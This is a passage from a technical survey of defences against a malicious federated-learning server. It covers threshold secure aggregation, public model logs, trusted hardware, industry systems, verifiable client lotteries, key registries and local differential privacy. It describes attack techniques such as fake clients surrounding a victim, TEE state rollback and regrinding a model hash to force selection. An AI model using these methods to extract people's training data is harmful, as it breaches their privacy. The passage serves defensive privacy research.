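| Surrounding the victim with fake clients | Yes, and the model can be genuine |

Consistency still makes some of these attacks harder because the server can no longer suppress the honest clients' updates. If a round has enough clients, those updates can defeat trap weights, but SEER can still work when secure aggregation combines updates from several clients.

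Suimon and colleagues take a different approach and limit what the sum can reveal. Ordinary secure aggregation exposes an entry of the victim's update if every other client's value there is zero. In their protocol, the server learns an entry only if at least *t* clients contributed a non-zero value:

1. Each client adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries.
2. The server tells a group of helper clients which entries were non-zero for each client.
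3. The helpers release the masks only for entries with at least *t* contributors.

If the server invents contributors, the masks it gets back do not match the ones in the sum, so the entry stays hidden. To save time, the researchers protect only selected fully connected layers, which make up 5% to 40% of the update.

This protects against full gradient suppression and against a shared tampered model that leaves most entries at zero. But very small values count as contributions, so a server can still pass the threshold by sending most clients a well-trained model. The server also learns which protected entries were non-zero for each client, which is all it would need in a canary-gradient attack on a protected layer. Suimon and colleagues do not aim to prevent attacks that infer such properties.

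### Publishing every model

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* suggests publishing the shared model, for example on a blockchain, so that the server cannot change it after release. A client could then check its copy against the public record without contacting other clients.

A public record would also give newcomers the history they lack. A phone selected for the first time in round 1,000 could download the models from rounds 990 and 999, then compare losses and gradients as a regular participant would. A model with 10 million 32-bit parameters takes up 40 megabytes, so two earlier models would add 80 megabytes to the phone's download. Storing all the models from a run of 3,000 rounds would take 120 gigabytes, but the log itself needs to hold only their hashes.

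The server can still publish a tampered model, but doing so leaves permanent evidence that outsiders with more computing power than a phone can examine. This may deter a company that fears exposure, although an auditor who finds the tampering a week later cannot retrieve the data that clients have already sent. Outsiders would also see every intermediate model, which *Reconstructing Individual Data Points* considers acceptable because hundreds or thousands of clients receive each model anyway.

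The log's operator may be dishonest too. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that these logs typically use a Merkle tree, in which one short hash covers the entire history. Anyone who has saved that hash can detect later changes to old entries. But an operator could show different histories to different readers, so readers have to compare their copies or rely on independent witnesses. If the federated-learning server runs the log by itself, clients face the same problem as before.

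A log also cannot prove that a new model came from the clients' updates. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could do this, but Suimon and colleagues warn that these proofs greatly increase computation.

Clients could instead compute the new model themselves. In *EIFL* (2026), the server forwards encrypted messages, and the clients remove the masks and compute the aggregated model. Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the sum is pointless if the server alone then updates the parameters, so it matters that clients do the update themselves. This approach suits hospitals better than phones because hospitals take part in consecutive rounds. A new client would still have to get the current model from someone else.

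### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. It can produce an attestation, a signed report that includes a hash of the code it is running. A client can compare this hash with that of the published code before sending any data.

The protection depends on what the attested code does. If it both aggregates the updates and produces the next model, the server cannot substitute a tampered one. If it only aggregates, the server can still tamper with the model before sending it out. Daly and colleagues describe an earlier Meta training system, Papaya, in which phones compute gradients and trusted hardware aggregates them. On that description, the hardware protects the phones' updates but does not stop the server from tampering with the model it sends them.

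A TEE also loses its memory in a crash, so it usually saves an encrypted copy of its state on ordinary storage. The server cannot read or edit the copy, but it can load an older one and make the TEE repeat a round. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) considers a form of differentially private training in which the noise in each round depends on the noise in earlier ones. It shows that a server could repeat a round with different clients to work out the earlier noise and recover the raw updates.

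Takagi and Hasegawa's solution is to have randomly chosen clients audit the TEE's state before each aggregation finishes. If one client in ten colludes with the server and eight random auditors must all approve, the chance that all eight are colluders is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. They give this as an example of the failure rate their system can achieve, though its actual rules must also allow for clients that drop out. Each auditor does only a small, fixed amount of extra work.

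*Reconstructing Individual Data Points* warns that the hardware itself can also be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or memory use.

### What Google, Meta and Apple have built

Google's recent systems rely on trusted hardware and public logs. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that produces statistics about how people use AI tools. Outsiders can check without Google's cooperation whether its privacy guarantees hold.

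Google applied the same approach to training models for its Gboard keyboard. According to Daly and colleagues, a phone's owner could inspect the software on the phone in the older system, with substantial effort, but could not verify what the server ran. In the new system, the phone encrypts its training data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service releases decryption keys only to those programs. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the key service's software both appear in a public log.

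The key service runs on several TEEs and keeps a record that the operator cannot roll back. If a program released a model after round 200 and crashed in round 206, it can restart from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

The change also improved training. For a Japanese model, Google collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, more than twice as many as in the older system's whole training run. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used about a third of the privacy budget. Google tested it with 3.5 million devices in each group and found no significant worsening in typing speed or in how often users changed its suggestions.

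Phones in this system do not train a model, so the attacks described so far do not apply directly. Fake clients are also less useful, because the program adds the full noise inside the trusted hardware. Two risks remain. A phone checks only that a program is in the log, so outsiders have to read the code to see whether it is harmless. And if the hardware fails, the attacker gets the training data without having to reconstruct it from gradients.

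Meta uses a similar check when collecting statistics. In its *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), outsiders can audit the code, and each phone confirms that it is connected to a genuine TEE running that code before sending any data.

*Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple, proposes a design that does not depend on trusted hardware. Each phone's contribution is split between two or more servers, so that no server can read it alone. This works as long as at least one server is honest. Phones decide at random whether to contribute, and an anonymity service hides which ones did.

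### Choosing participants by lottery

None of the consistency checks stops a server from surrounding a victim with fake clients. Preventing this requires someone other than the server to control who takes part.

Jiang and colleagues let clients select themselves with a verifiable random function. Each client combines its secret key with the round number to produce a random number and a proof that it calculated the number correctly. The client joins the round only if its number is below a set limit, and the other participants check the proof. A client cannot try again for a better number, because each combination of key and round number gives only one valid result.

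In the earlier example, there are 100,000 clients, 1% of them fake, and each round uses 50. The limit is set so that about 65 clients volunteer, in case some rounds attract fewer than expected. The server is supposed to pick 50 of these at random. Even if it discards only honest volunteers, the expected share of fakes rises from 1% to no more than about 1.3%, or 0.65 fake clients per round.

The lottery lengthened each training round by less than 10% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. But it does not solve the problem of missing baselines, which arises even when sampling is honest. The server can no longer choose exactly when the victim takes part, but it can still discard a victim that volunteers in an early round.

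Other designs take the lottery's input from a source the server should not control. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* has clients use randomness from a blockchain, and Ma and colleagues use a public source of random numbers.

*Dordis* (2022) suggests that the server run the lottery itself, using the current model's hash as input, and argues that a server could not easily manipulate the model to get the result it wants. This is convincing for a server trying to surround a victim with fake clients, since the chance that 49 random participants are all fake is about 10⁻⁹⁸ when 1% of all clients are fake. It is less convincing for a server that only wants to include a particular victim, because changing the last digit of one parameter gives a new hash. If the victim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected, about a thousand attempts would normally be enough.

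### Can a key registry keep out fake clients?

Signed hashes, model-dependent masks and lotteries all need a PKI, and researchers disagree about how much protection a PKI provides. Following earlier work on secure aggregation, Pasquini and colleagues assume that a PKI rules out simple attacks with fake clients. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points*, however, argues that the server can register its own fake clients before training starts, and that the key-collection stage also relies on the server behaving honestly.

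The objection is sound, because a PKI shows that a message came from the holder of a registered key, but not that a separate person or organisation holds each key. It stops the server from impersonating an existing client. Jiang and colleagues assume a registry that clients contact directly, without going through the server, yet they allow for any number of fake clients. Their lottery only keeps the share of fakes in each round close to the share in the registry, so if half the registered clients are fake, about half the participants will be too.

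Fake clients also undermine the consistency checks. They can sign whatever hash the victim expects, and the server knows the masks they share with the victim.

A PKI therefore protects against fake clients only as well as its admission rules exclude them. Ten hospitals can check one another's identities before they exchange keys, but millions of phone owners cannot. Ma and colleagues suggest a public log of keys, which would let clients notice if someone replaced their key but would not reveal which other clients are fake. Talwar and colleagues propose that each phone use an anonymous credential to prove it is a genuine device, with a limit on how often it can contribute. An attacker would then have to obtain real devices, which costs more than inventing accounts. However, the company that vouches for the devices may also run the server.

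### Adding noise locally

With local differential privacy, a client does not have to trust anyone else. It clips its update, scaling it down to a maximum norm, and adds enough random noise that the result reveals little about any of its data. This guarantee holds whatever model the server sent and whoever else takes part. The method limits what the server gains from tampering but does not detect it.

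Pasquini and colleagues point out that even local noise does not hide *whose* data an isolated update came from.

The average update is less accurate when each client adds its own noise than when a trusted party adds noise to the sum. Suppose 6,500 clients each clip their update to a norm of 1, and the model has 10 million parameters. If a trusted party adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of the sum, the noise in the average update has a norm of about 0.5. If every client adds that much noise to its own update, the noise in the average is √6,500, or about 81, times as large, with a norm of about 39. Before noise is added, the average update has a norm of at most 1.

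A client might add less noise to keep the model useful, but a server can exploit this by tampering with the model. Clipping limits the total norm of a layer's gradient but not how much each neuron contributes to it. If 1,000 neurons contribute equally to a total norm of 1, each has a gradient of norm 0.03. If the server arranges for only 100 to contribute, each can have a norm of 0.1, which makes the signal from the data about three times stronger relative to the same noise. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points* tested this kind of manipulation and recovered clearer images from the neurons the server favoured.

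The client also has to count every round in which it reuses the same data, since each noisy update reveals a little more about that data. A hospital that takes part in 200 rounds therefore needs much more noise per round than a phone that takes part once.

A hospital can write or audit its own training software and set the noise, but phone owners usually cannot, because the software is proprietary and often comes from the same company that runs the server. That company also decides whether the phone inspects parameters, compares hashes or saves earlier models.
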